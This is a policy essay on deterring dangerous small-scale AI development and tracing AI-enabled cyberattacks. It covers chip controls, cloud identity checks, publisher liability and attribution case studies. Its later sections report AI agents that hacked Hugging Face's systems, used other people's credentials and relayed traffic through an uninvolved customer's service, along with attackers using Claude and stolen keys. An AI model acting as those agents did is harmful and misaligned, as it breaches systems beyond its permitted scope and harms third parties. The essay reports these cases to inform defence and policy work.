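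In a follow-up experiment by Alexander Testa, Maimon and others, the banner did not significantly affect whether intruders explored the system or changed its file permissions, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. Maimon told START, a research consortium on terrorism, that the 2014 results should apply to most computers but not to government and financial networks, which attract more sophisticated hackers.

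Restrictive deterrence is useful against harm that builds up gradually, but much less so when the whole loss comes in a single step. Shortening a break-in usually reduces the damage, but it might do no good if the intruder has come to copy a dangerous model, because one complete copy is enough.

### Threatening the people around a terrorist

Terrorists seem harder to deter than teenagers with booters. After the attacks of September 2001, many analysts thought threats were useless against people who were ready to die. Davis and Jenkins (2002) partly disagreed in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a study for the US Defense Department's research agency. They thought deterrence alone was too limited and naive a concept for a war on terrorism, but they warned against thinking of al-Qaeda as one person with one set of wishes. It consisted of leaders, lieutenants, financiers, logisticians,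 recruiters and foot soldiers, along with preachers and sympathisers, and some of them had a lot to lose.

Davis and Jenkins's best example is the wealthy financier who lives comfortably and sends money in secret. A threat to his fortune or freedom could stop him even if nothing would stop the leader he funds. The leaders also cared about risk. They would sacrifice a foot soldier, but they cared very much whether the mission succeeded, and dying in a failed attack had less appeal than dying in a spectacular one. Davis and Jenkins concluded that uncertainty could deter even hardened terrorists from attacking a particular target. This is deterrence by denial, because the leaders fear failure rather than punishment.

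Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, answered three common arguments against using threats to deter terrorists. The first is that terrorists are irrational, but research reviewed in the paper suggests that terrorist groups usually rank their priorities and choose methods to suit them. The second is that terrorists want their goals too badly to fear punishment. Trager and Zagorcheva replied that parts of the support network are less motivated, particularly in the early stages of planning a big attack, and that states can threaten a group's political aims instead of its members' lives. The third is that terrorists have no "return address" to retaliate against, but a state may be able to damage their political cause without finding them.

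Their main case was the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its political demands and could withdraw these concessions if it helped al-Qaeda. The authors thought the risk of losing them could persuade the group to refuse to help al-Qaeda and perhaps even to provide intelligence.

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that a deterrent threat always includes an offer that the person who refrains will be better off. Lawmakers could easily forget this when writing penalties for small developers. If building a dangerous AI already carries a life sentence, a developer who has built one faces no further punishment for releasing it. A shorter sentence for developers who hand over their model before releasing it would give them a reason not to release it.

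Threatening supporters also raises a moral problem. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* accepts that deterrence might in theory work against parts of a terrorist organisation, but argues that the policies needed would directly conflict with America's core values. A neighbour who let the three friends use his spare room, thinking they were mining cryptocurrency, should not go to prison for it. If only supporters who know what is going on can fairly be punished, the threat covers only some of the network's supporters.

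### When AI does the helpers' work

Suppose an attack needs six helpers, and the threat of prison gives each one an independent 30 percent chance of refusing. All six would agree only about 12 percent of the time (0.7^6), so the threat would stop nearly nine in ten such plots even though most of the people approached would be willing to help.

The figure depends heavily on how easily the leader can find replacements. If he can ask up to three people for each job, the chance of filling all six rises to about 85 percent. Trager and Zagorcheva note in a footnote that deterring particular individuals weakens a group only if there aren't enough others willing to take their place. They thought this condition often held only to a limited degree in the terrorist networks of their day.

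An AI that can do the work is a more reliable replacement than any recruit. If it takes over four of the six jobs and there are no backup candidates for the other two, the chance of filling both is 49 percent. If it takes over all six, there are no helpers left to deter.

Helpers can also tell the police. If each of the six has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 26 percent, and the risk is greater for a leader who keeps looking for replacements. A person working alone with an AI does not face this risk. AI would therefore weaken deterrence both by removing the people who might refuse to help and by lowering the chance of getting caught.

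Part of the argument still holds. Any of the three friends could lose their nerve or confess in return for a lighter sentence. Some attacks need physical work that an AI can't yet do, such as making or delivering a weapon, and whoever does it can refuse. A lone attacker has no helpers to frighten, but may dread failure as much as al-Qaeda's leaders did, so good defences could still discourage them. Most small developers also depend on companies that sell chips, rent out computing power or publish models, although these companies rarely know what their customers intend and so are not accomplices in the ordinary sense.

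### From thousands of attacks to one

The largest worldwide fall that Collier and colleagues measured was 40 percent, and it lasted eight weeks. In the earlier illustration, with two expected catastrophes a year, threats stopped nine in ten deterrable people, which cut the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year from 86 percent to 25 percent. If threats stopped only 40 percent of those people, and kept doing so all year, the chance would be 71 percent.

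Deterring most offenders can still help with the rest, because it leaves investigators fewer people to look for. Suppose there are 1,000 offenders and investigators can catch 100 a year, so each has a 10 percent chance of getting caught. If 800 give up, the same investigators can catch half of those who remain, and may reach some of them before they do serious harm. This is probably the best argument for threatening casual offenders even if the main worry is a few extreme ones. It holds only if investigators can trace the remaining offenders, who are likely to be the most careful.

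The effect of threats on the number of catastrophes is much harder to measure than their effect on the number of booter attacks. Before the 2022 seizures, one network of decoys recorded about 45,000 attacks a week, so a large fall was visible almost immediately. Researchers have studied rarer crimes by using data from longer periods. Laura Dugan and colleagues, whose work Collier and his co-authors describe, used records of aircraft hijackings from 1931 to 2003. They found that metal detectors and increased enforcement significantly reduced hijackings, while tighter screening of baggage and customers did not. Metal detectors work mainly by denial, since they find weapons whether or not passengers fear prison.

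Nobody could wait for enough AI catastrophes to do the same. Suppose one would otherwise happen every ten years on average, and a law that worked would halve the rate. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe would be 37 percent if the law worked and 14 percent if it did nothing. Twenty such years would therefore be weak evidence for the law, though a government would be tempted to take credit for them. There would also have been no catastrophe if small developers had never been able to build such an AI.

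## The view that threats should be aimed at those who can be found

Indirect deterrence means threatening a third party whom the authorities can find, such as a supplier, host, publisher or state, so that it stops an actor whom they can't find. For the three anonymous friends, that third party could be the shop that sold them their graphics cards, the bank that handled the payment, the company whose model they might have started from, or the state they live in.

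Companies are often easier to threaten than individuals. Suppose a chip reseller would earn $5,000 from a suspicious sale but would lose $20 million if it were banned from buying more chips. Under the inequality p × S > G, the ban deters the sale if the reseller thinks its chance of getting caught is above 1 in 4,000.

If the law punishes a reseller only after its customer has done harm, investigators must first trace the harm to the customer, so the chance of punishment may be tiny. A duty to check customers avoids this problem. An inspector can pose as a buyer with false papers and find out whether the reseller checks them, years before any attack. The threat then depends on inspections, which a government can pay for, instead of on solving a crime.

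Such a duty is useful only if the company can learn something relevant about its customers. The shop knows that the friends bought graphics cards, but thousands of other people bought them to play games.

### Treating chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a detailed version of this approach. It argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium to keep dangerous AI away from terrorist groups and small pariah states.

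Anyone selling high-end AI chips would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale and move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips against the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. Officials would also verify the disposal of obsolete chips so that nobody could resell them secretly. If a chip turned up in unauthorised hands, whoever was responsible could face a fine, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments.

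Chips could do some of the checking themselves. A chip can estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places, and its built-in software could shut it down if it is in a prohibited country. The software could also require regular permission for the chip to keep running, or block connections to chips that aren't on an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

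The comparison with uranium works in that advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, so officials can count them. But physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, whereas researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less computation. Training also doesn't use up chips, so the same ones can produce one model after another. And millions of people own powerful graphics cards for harmless uses such as gaming, which isn't true of enriched uranium.

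American law already punishes chip smuggling. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported in March 2026 that the Justice Department had just charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass, according to Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

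*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) discusses the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objected that owners who know when auditors are coming can move illicit chips out first. The objection seems right, and surprise audits would fix the problem.

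The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but Eastland reports that the company has since told non-US customers that rent out AI chips to install software that can track the chips' location for government audits. It is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least in data centres.

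A seller's staff may be better placed than any auditor to notice a suspicious order. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill, still awaiting a vote in the House, that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected from export violations. An employee could earn $2 million to $6 million from a $20 million fine, which should make a dishonest reseller much more worried about getting caught.

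These measures are meant to stop large quantities of chips from reaching China and other restricted destinations. The office of the senator who introduced the whistleblower bill cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of over $100 million each. If deals of that size can escape detection, a small developer's purchase of ten chips would be hard to notice. The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement also wouldn't apply to chips bought and used inside the United States.

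### What cloud companies can ask

Developers can rent processors over the internet instead of buying chips. The cloud company knows how many processors each account uses, for how long, and who pays. A government could require the company to check customers' identities, and could threaten it with fines or the loss of its chip supply.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 works by controlling the supply of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop people from getting around export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data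 centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. That amount is the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Suppliers can't protect themselves by not asking questions. Another law firm's summary, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), says that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has customers from the restricted countries. If the data centre won't or can't answer, and nothing else settles the matter, the law presumes that the supplier knew. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced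 Computing* (2026) adds that the government expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's customer checks. By threatening the supplier, the government gives it a strong reason to make the data centre check its customers.

The threshold works well against companies training the largest models. A training run the size of Grok 4's (246 million chip-hours) would take about 37 years on 750 H100s. But the 3,360 chip-hours that Byrnes imagines would take about four and a half hours on the same chips. The rule also would not apply to three friends in Canada, however many chips they rented for themselves.

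An earlier proposal would have reached smaller customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published in January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report any transaction they knew could let a foreigner train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious hacking, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not finalised in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy of the text from March 2025.

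The House of Representatives passed a different measure, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It would let the Commerce Department license remote access to controlled chips and punish violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate was still considering it in July. Both the Act and the 2024 proposal concern foreign users, so neither would cover an American developer renting from an American company.

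Even if every cloud company had to check identities, the checks' effectiveness would depend on the least careful company. Suppose there are 20 companies, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of spotting a false identity. A developer who tries all 20 has a 64 percent chance of getting past at least one. If the companies shared their refusals quickly enough to stop the developer after three attempts, the chance would fall to 14 percent.

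### Hosts and payment firms

Hosting firms store websites and files, so they can remove a dangerous model or cut off the server that controls an attack. They usually don't know what a file can do until someone complains, but a government could require them to act on a warning and fine them if they ignored it. Such pressure can work for a while, as it did when the forum owner closed his booter section after a call from the FBI. However, a host can't remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

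The 2024 proposal would also have covered many companies that only help move internet traffic. Slack, Duffy and colleagues' *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* lists proxy services, content delivery networks (which store copies of websites close to their visitors) and services that translate web names into numerical addresses. Checking every foreign customer could heavily burden such firms. Most members of i2Coalition, a trade group that commented on the plan, are small or medium-sized businesses, according to its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

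Payment firms see who paid whom and how much, and a government could threaten to revoke their licences unless they block known sellers of criminal services. Such blocking is more useful against a business that needs thousands of paying customers, such as a booter, than against a developer who pays once. A $7,000 payment to a cloud company looks like any small firm's computing bill.

### Publishers of open-weight models, and their insurers

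A small developer who adapts an open-weight model depends on the company that published it. The publisher can't see what people do with their copies, but it can test the model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Hendrycks and colleagues would like an international ban on publishing models as capable as expert virologists, because nobody can recall a model once it is public. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) similarly recommends limiting publication of the most powerful models and keeping malicious actors away from large computing clusters.

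Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that the law presume AI developers partly responsible when someone uses their systems maliciously to cause significant harm. Developers would then have a reason to improve their safeguards without waiting for officials to specify them. But companies can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for all the harm they cause, and liability beyond what they can pay doesn't deter them further. Suppose a publisher worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but even a fully liable publisher would expect to lose only $50 million, because it can't lose more than it has. If it expected to earn $200 million from the release, it would go ahead.

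Compulsory insurance would help with smaller harms. An insurer could demand safety tests, charge more for risky models and refuse to cover the worst, and the government could fine anyone who released a powerful model without cover. But an insurer can go bankrupt too, so it has the same reason as the developer to neglect the largest losses. For those, a heavy fine for releasing a model that fails a safety test is probably better than liability, because it doesn't depend on the damage happening or on anyone tracing it to the developer.

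The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, was the closest US law came to controlling published models. It placed export controls on the trained parameters of certain advanced closed-weight models, but exempted models whose weights were published. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it. A US-only limit would also do little about models published elsewhere, such as the Chinese model used in the Firefox attacks.

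### Holding states answerable

States can pass laws, send police and extradite suspects, so some threats are aimed at them. There is a precedent in nuclear policy. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President George W. Bush said the United States would hold North Korea fully accountable if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to others. A state might give terrorists a bomb to hurt an enemy without facing retaliation. That advantage disappears if the state expects the victim to trace the bomb and respond as though the state had used it.

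The threat is credible because terrorists can't easily make plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only a few states have enough for a bomb, so there are few suspects, and handing over a weapon is normally a deliberate decision by leaders who could lose their country. The same reasoning would apply if a government gave a dangerous AI model to a terrorist group. It hardly applies to the three friends, who may have trained their AI from scratch or adapted a model that anyone could download. In either case, no state has given them anything, and their own government may never have heard of them.

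A threat influences a state only to the extent that the state can change the outcome. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone will launch a catastrophic AI attack from its territory, and other countries threaten sanctions that would cost it $100 billion. If better policing could lower the chance to 2 percent, the threat makes that policing worth up to $8 billion to the state. If the attackers use home computers and policing could lower the chance only to 9.5 percent, the policing is worth up to $500 million. The threat also gives the state a reason to hide evidence that an attack came from its territory.

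It seems fairer, and more effective, to punish states for failing to do what they can, such as passing laws against releasing dangerous models, answering requests from foreign police, and handing over suspects. Threats could do some good against governments that shelter offenders, perhaps including Russia, where attacks did not fall significantly after the Webstresser takedown. When a state lacks the means, help may work better than threats. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States started a programme that helped contain the danger from Russia's unsecured enriched uranium and chemical weapons.

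The November 2026 rule threatens states directly, but more narrowly. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because someone there might divert them. Malaysia's trade minister had said the previous week that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures would help officials find a hidden data centre, but not a graphics card in someone's home.

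### From a data centre to a single card

The fewer processors a developer needs, the fewer parties can see anything unusual.

| What the developer uses | Who still sees something | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre with thousands of chips | Chip maker, resellers, power company, inspectors with satellite images | A huge order, a large building, heavy power use |
| About ten rented H100s | Cloud company, payment firm | An account, a name that may be false, a bill of about $7,000 |
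| One new graphics card at home | Shop, payment firm | An ordinary purchase |
| One second-hand card bought for cash | The previous owner | A stranger with cash |

A developer who downloads an open-weight model gives the hosting site one more clue to their identity, an internet address, which they may have disguised. The site doesn't get an address if the developer copies the model from a friend's memory stick instead.

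Most of the proposed chip features also don't help at this scale. Locating a chip to within tens of kilometres can show that it has left the country, but a card in the friends' spare room is where its seller expected it to be. Limits on connecting chips make it harder to combine a thousand gaming cards, but don't affect a developer who needs only one. Requiring regular permission to run would still work on a single card if its owner couldn't disable the feature. But then every gamer's card would need permission too, and whoever granted it would still have to know which owner was dangerous.

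Finding that owner would be extremely hard. Suppose ten million people buy a suitable card each year and ten of them are dangerous. A test that flagged all ten, and wrongly flagged only one innocent buyer in a thousand, would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged buyer in a thousand would be dangerous. But if only 1,000 customers a year rented enough chips to train a frontier model, officials could interview every one of them.

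Hendrycks and colleagues accept that keeping these technologies from rogue actors is not a permanent solution, but they think it would give governments time to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. The amount of time depends on how quickly the hardware requirement falls, and a stolen or published model could suddenly shorten it.

### Catching the careless

A supporter of these duties could reply that many small developers won't try hard to hide. A careless experimenter has no reason to use a false name and may well rent processors with a personal credit card. Suppose 80 of 100 small developers behave like this, the other 20 hide successfully, and checks stop nine in ten of the careless ones, leaving 28 developers. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 63 percent to about 25 percent.

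This is a large benefit, even though the system caught none of the people who hid. It would be much smaller if those 20 people accounted for most of the danger, as Bostrom's argument suggests they might. Some careless developers might switch to home hardware if renting became a nuisance, although many would probably give up or choose a safer project. The records could also help investigators after an attack.

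Innocent users would bear much of the burden. The Blaze's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), an opinion piece, argued that broad controls on cloud services would drive allies and legitimate customers towards Chinese suppliers. It called for rules that distinguish a massive training run from ordinary use of a model, and a Canadian researcher from a laboratory linked to the Chinese military. A high threshold achieves much of this, but it also lets through a developer who needs only ten chips. A threshold low enough to catch that developer would also cover university groups and start-ups, some of which would have to wait for approval or pay for checks they could barely afford.

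Identity checks also create records that governments can abuse and criminals can steal. A dissident who rents a server to publish leaked documents has good reasons to stay anonymous. Companies could reduce this risk by checking identities only for large rentals and deleting the records after a few years, but they would lose some evidence about slow or small projects.

Duties on model publishers avoid most of these privacy problems, because a publisher can test a model without knowing who will use it. They would also affect only a few companies if they applied only to the most capable models. But they would harm open research more than the other duties would. Outside researchers use published parameters to study how models work and look for faults, and a ban on publishing them would leave researchers dependent on the access companies chose to give. Governments could license trusted laboratories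 to study the restricted models, though each additional copy would increase the risk of theft.

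## Whether an AI-enabled attack can be traced to its source

A government can't punish the people behind an attack until investigators trace it to them, though it can fine a cloud company for careless checks without solving any crime. If AI carried out much of the attack, investigators have to establish that there was an attack, that the attacker used AI, which model it was, and whose computer or account ran it. They must then connect that computer or account to a person.

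Investigators can find an attacker's server without learning which AI model the attacker used, and police were tracing hackers long before AI could write an attack. Identifying the model helps most when a company runs it for customers, because the company can look up which account gave the instructions. When attackers run a model on their own hardware, no company has those records, so investigators have to rely on older methods.

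### Who holds the evidence

| Question | Who usually has the evidence | What remains if attackers run their own model |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody attack? | The victim, in its logs and altered files | The same evidence |
| Did they use AI? | The victim, in the pace and pattern of the actions; the AI company, in its logs | The victim's evidence |
| Which model? | The AI company, in its logs and access keys | Files on a captured server, perhaps the style of the code |
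| Whose computer or account? | The AI company, payment firms and network companies | Network records, payments for servers, the attackers' habits and mistakes |

Even the first step, establishing what happened, can take months. In 2016 Australia's first online census crashed within hours, and people suspected foreign spies. Investigators eventually found that an amateur attack had brought down a badly built system. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) describes this case and adds that organisations reportedly take eight months on average to identify and contain a data breach. But the evidence is in the victim's own records, so the attacker's hardware hardly matters at this stage.

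Speed is the most obvious sign of AI, though a simple script can also send thousands of requests a second. An intruder that responds sensibly to unexpected replies in hundreds of places at once is stronger evidence. Google's threat researchers found that the AI hacking tools now in use "trade stealth for velocity", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The tools leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch, but the researchers expect them to become stealthier.

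Identifying the model used in an attack helps investigators find the attacker only if few people could have run it. If the model exists only inside one laboratory, they have nearly found the source, unless someone stole the model. If anyone could have downloaded it, identifying it barely narrows the search. A model that a small group trained from scratch would match nothing on record. Investigators could rule out the known models and infer that an unknown developer existed, but they would not know where to look.

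Investigators could link a home-made model to its makers because no other model would have exactly the same parameters. If the friends' AI copied itself onto hacked machines, investigators could recover a copy and compare it with the files on a suspect's computer. A match would be very strong evidence, but they would first need to find a suspect.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems in July 2026. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, so the post is a good record of how far a technically skilled victim could trace an attack on its own.

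The company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion, using a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The system was apparently built on a tool for security research. Hugging Face did not know which model the system used, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. It also called in outside specialists and informed law enforcement.

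The intruders were OpenAI's own models, which the company was testing with reduced safeguards, so neither suggestion was right. OpenAI didn't know this either. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, from 9 to 13 July the models used an account at another company to store data, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI.

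On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate strange activity inside its own network, which at first seemed unrelated to the breach at Hugging Face. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files from the outside storage account and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the breach, and that its own investigation had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) publicly identified its models as the source on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended and five days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

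Hugging Face's records therefore contained the name of a server belonging to the source, which might eventually have led the company to OpenAI without any help. But investigators have good reason to distrust such clues, because attackers often work through other people's machines. OpenAI's models also relayed some of their traffic through an application that belonged to an uninvolved customer of a cloud company.

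The case was close to an accidental blind test. Within about a week, Hugging Face had correctly worked out that an AI was attacking it, but had not identified the model or publicly named an operator. One week-long case can't show what the investigators would have found in six months.

If the three friends had run the same attack from their spare room, Hugging Face would have had much the same log, but nobody would have contacted the company about the stolen credentials. The friends could also have told their AI to work more slowly. At one action a minute, the 17,000 actions would have taken about twelve days and looked much more like the work of people.

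The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later analysed the incident. OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis is an outside check on how the models behaved, but the period it covers ended a week before OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records.

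### The espionage campaign of 2025

The provider of a model can sometimes trace an attack before the victims notice it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims. In November it disclosed the campaign, attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reported that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

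Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains how the company knew the AI was working largely alone. At the busiest times, the accounts sent several requests a second. Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, which suggested that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A victim could have noticed the speed, but only Anthropic could compare the model's inputs and outputs.

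The attackers relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools, which would have given a victim little evidence of who they were. Anthropic could see only what they did with Claude. If they had used an open-weight model on their own servers, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban or requests to count.

Outsiders had trouble checking Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic had declared "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but a security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that the company gave no hint of how it knew. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are details from an intrusion that other defenders can use to look for signs of the same attack (University of Melbourne, *An AI lab says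 Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*).

Governments usually need evidence that a court or an ally can check before they punish anyone. Anthropic kept its evidence private, and may have had good reason to, since publishing it could help other attackers hide. The company has since become more open, and in September 2026 it published indicators of compromise for several other groups, including internet addresses they had used.

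### When the account belongs to somebody else

Attackers can either pay for access to a commercial model or steal it. Customers' software connects to an AI company through an access key, a long password that identifies the account to bill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that a stolen key gives attackers both free computing power and cover, because their activity appears under the rightful owner's name.

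In one case Anthropic reported, a single French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, think tanks and media in the spring of 2026. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist wrote a tool that searched public software packages for exposed keys and switched between them, so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic still discovered the campaign and learned a good deal about how it worked, but did not name the hacktivist.

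Large bills can expose this kind of theft, though sometimes too late. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, handled cases in 2026 in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. In another case, a network of hacked machines made millions of requests in about 24 hours before anyone cancelled the stolen credentials. Underground shops resell such access, which puts another person between the attacker and the account.

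If investigators blame the owner of a stolen key, they punish an innocent person, and they also weaken the threat. As Trager and Zagorcheva noted, a threat works only if people who refrain end up better off. Suppose someone who refrains still has a probability q of being wrongly punished. The condition for deterrence then becomes

(p − q) × S > G.

In the earlier example of a $1 million gain and a $10 million punishment, a 12 percent chance of punishment is enough to deter. But if the same person would face a 3 percent chance of punishment for doing nothing, attacking raises the risk by only 9 percentage points, which is too little to deter them. For most people, the chance of being punished for doing nothing is close to zero. It could be much higher for the few hobbyists known for training unusual models, because the police would probably suspect them first.

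### Servers without an owner

Two investigations since October 2026 began with evidence from outside the AI companies' customer records. In November, Google described a server that attackers had left exposed to the internet. It ran a system called exploit_agent, which compared popular web software before and after security updates, worked out what each update had fixed, wrote an attack on unpatched copies and launched it with no human involved. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) notes that the system left noisy forensic traces.

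The server held much evidence, including data stolen from victims and a configuration file with access keys for AI models. The choice of victims suggested that the attacker was interested in French websites, and comments in the file were in Russian. However, over 200 million people speak Russian, and an attacker who wanted to mislead investigators could write comments in any language. The system used both commercial models and models running locally. If the keys weren't stolen, the commercial providers might be able to use them to identify the account holder, but the local models have no provider account to trace.

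Japan's computer emergency centre, JPCERT/CC, led the other investigation. With foreign security companies, it found about a thousand servers that attackers had probably used to prepare or carry out AI-assisted attacks, according to LB.ua's *Японія виявила близько тисячі серверів які могли використовувати для кібератак* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report by Japan's Kyodo news agency. Most hosted AI tools, such as Artex, a security-testing program. One also held traces of a coding tool made with Anthropic's AI. The investigators were still tracking 600 to 700 of the servers, but the summary does not name any operators.

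Finding a server helps investigators because someone had to rent it, connect to it or hack into it. Thieves also have to collect what they steal, which leaves a connection to follow. But an attacker who only wants to cause damage may not need that connection. An AI that can work alone could spread from one hacked machine to the next without further instructions, and the trail might end at a hospital's unpatched computer. Hugging Face observed a partly similar attack in July, in which the controlling system kept moving itself between public online services.

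### Whose records gave the answer?

The table covers cases in which the source is public and the two recent ones in which it is not.

| Incident | When it happened | When the source became public | Who identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | Detected in mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | Anthropic, from activity on its platform |
| AI agents' use of six Hugging Face users' credentials | 26 May 2026 | By 26 August 2026 | OpenAI, from its own investigation |
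| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | OpenAI, after matching records with Hugging Face |
| Attacks on European political groups | Spring 2026 | September 2026, as one French-speaking operator | Anthropic, from activity on its platform |
| Espionage by a group probably based in Changsha, China | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | September 2026 | Anthropic, from activity on its platform |
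| Attacks by exploit_agent | Reported in November 2026 | Not public, beyond the language | Nobody; Google found an exposed server |
| About a thousand servers with AI hacking tools | Since at least October 2026 | Not public | Nobody; JPCERT/CC and its partners found the servers |

In every case where the source was identified, the company that made the model supplied much of the information that identified it. In the OpenAI cases, OpenAI was also the operator and admitted responsibility. Google and JPCERT/CC, which started from attackers' servers, have not publicly named anyone, though both investigations are recent and may still succeed.

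Outsiders can sometimes trace an attack without the AI provider's help. Anthropic also caught a Russian espionage group that used Claude to attack Ukrainian and European government targets. Its conclusion agreed with earlier public reporting that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a team of Russian state hackers. Investigators have followed that team for years and can compare each new operation with earlier ones, which they can't do for a small developer who attacks only once.

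In its report on the July intrusion, OpenAI also described the agents' use of six people's credentials in May. It said it had no evidence that the two incidents were connected. The May incident might never have become public without the intrusion, so other incidents may be missing from the public record.

### The cases that nobody solved

The table probably makes attribution look easier than it is. Providers can investigate only the attacks that pass through their models, and they tend to publish the ones they understand. Suppose there are 100 AI-enabled attacks, 40 using commercial models and 60 using models on the attackers' own hardware. Providers trace 30 of the 40, and other investigators trace 3 of the 60. Someone who looked only at solved cases would see 33 successes, 91 percent of them by providers, even though an attacker using their own hardware had only a 5 percent chance of being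 traced.

By mid-November, the public catalogue *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) had collected 289 published reports of attacks since 2023. It lists AI use as confirmed in 146 of them. The reports name the model in only 119 cases, or 41 percent, and in 201 cases the information comes from a single independent publisher. The catalogue counts only published reports, so it omits attacks that nobody recognised or wrote about.

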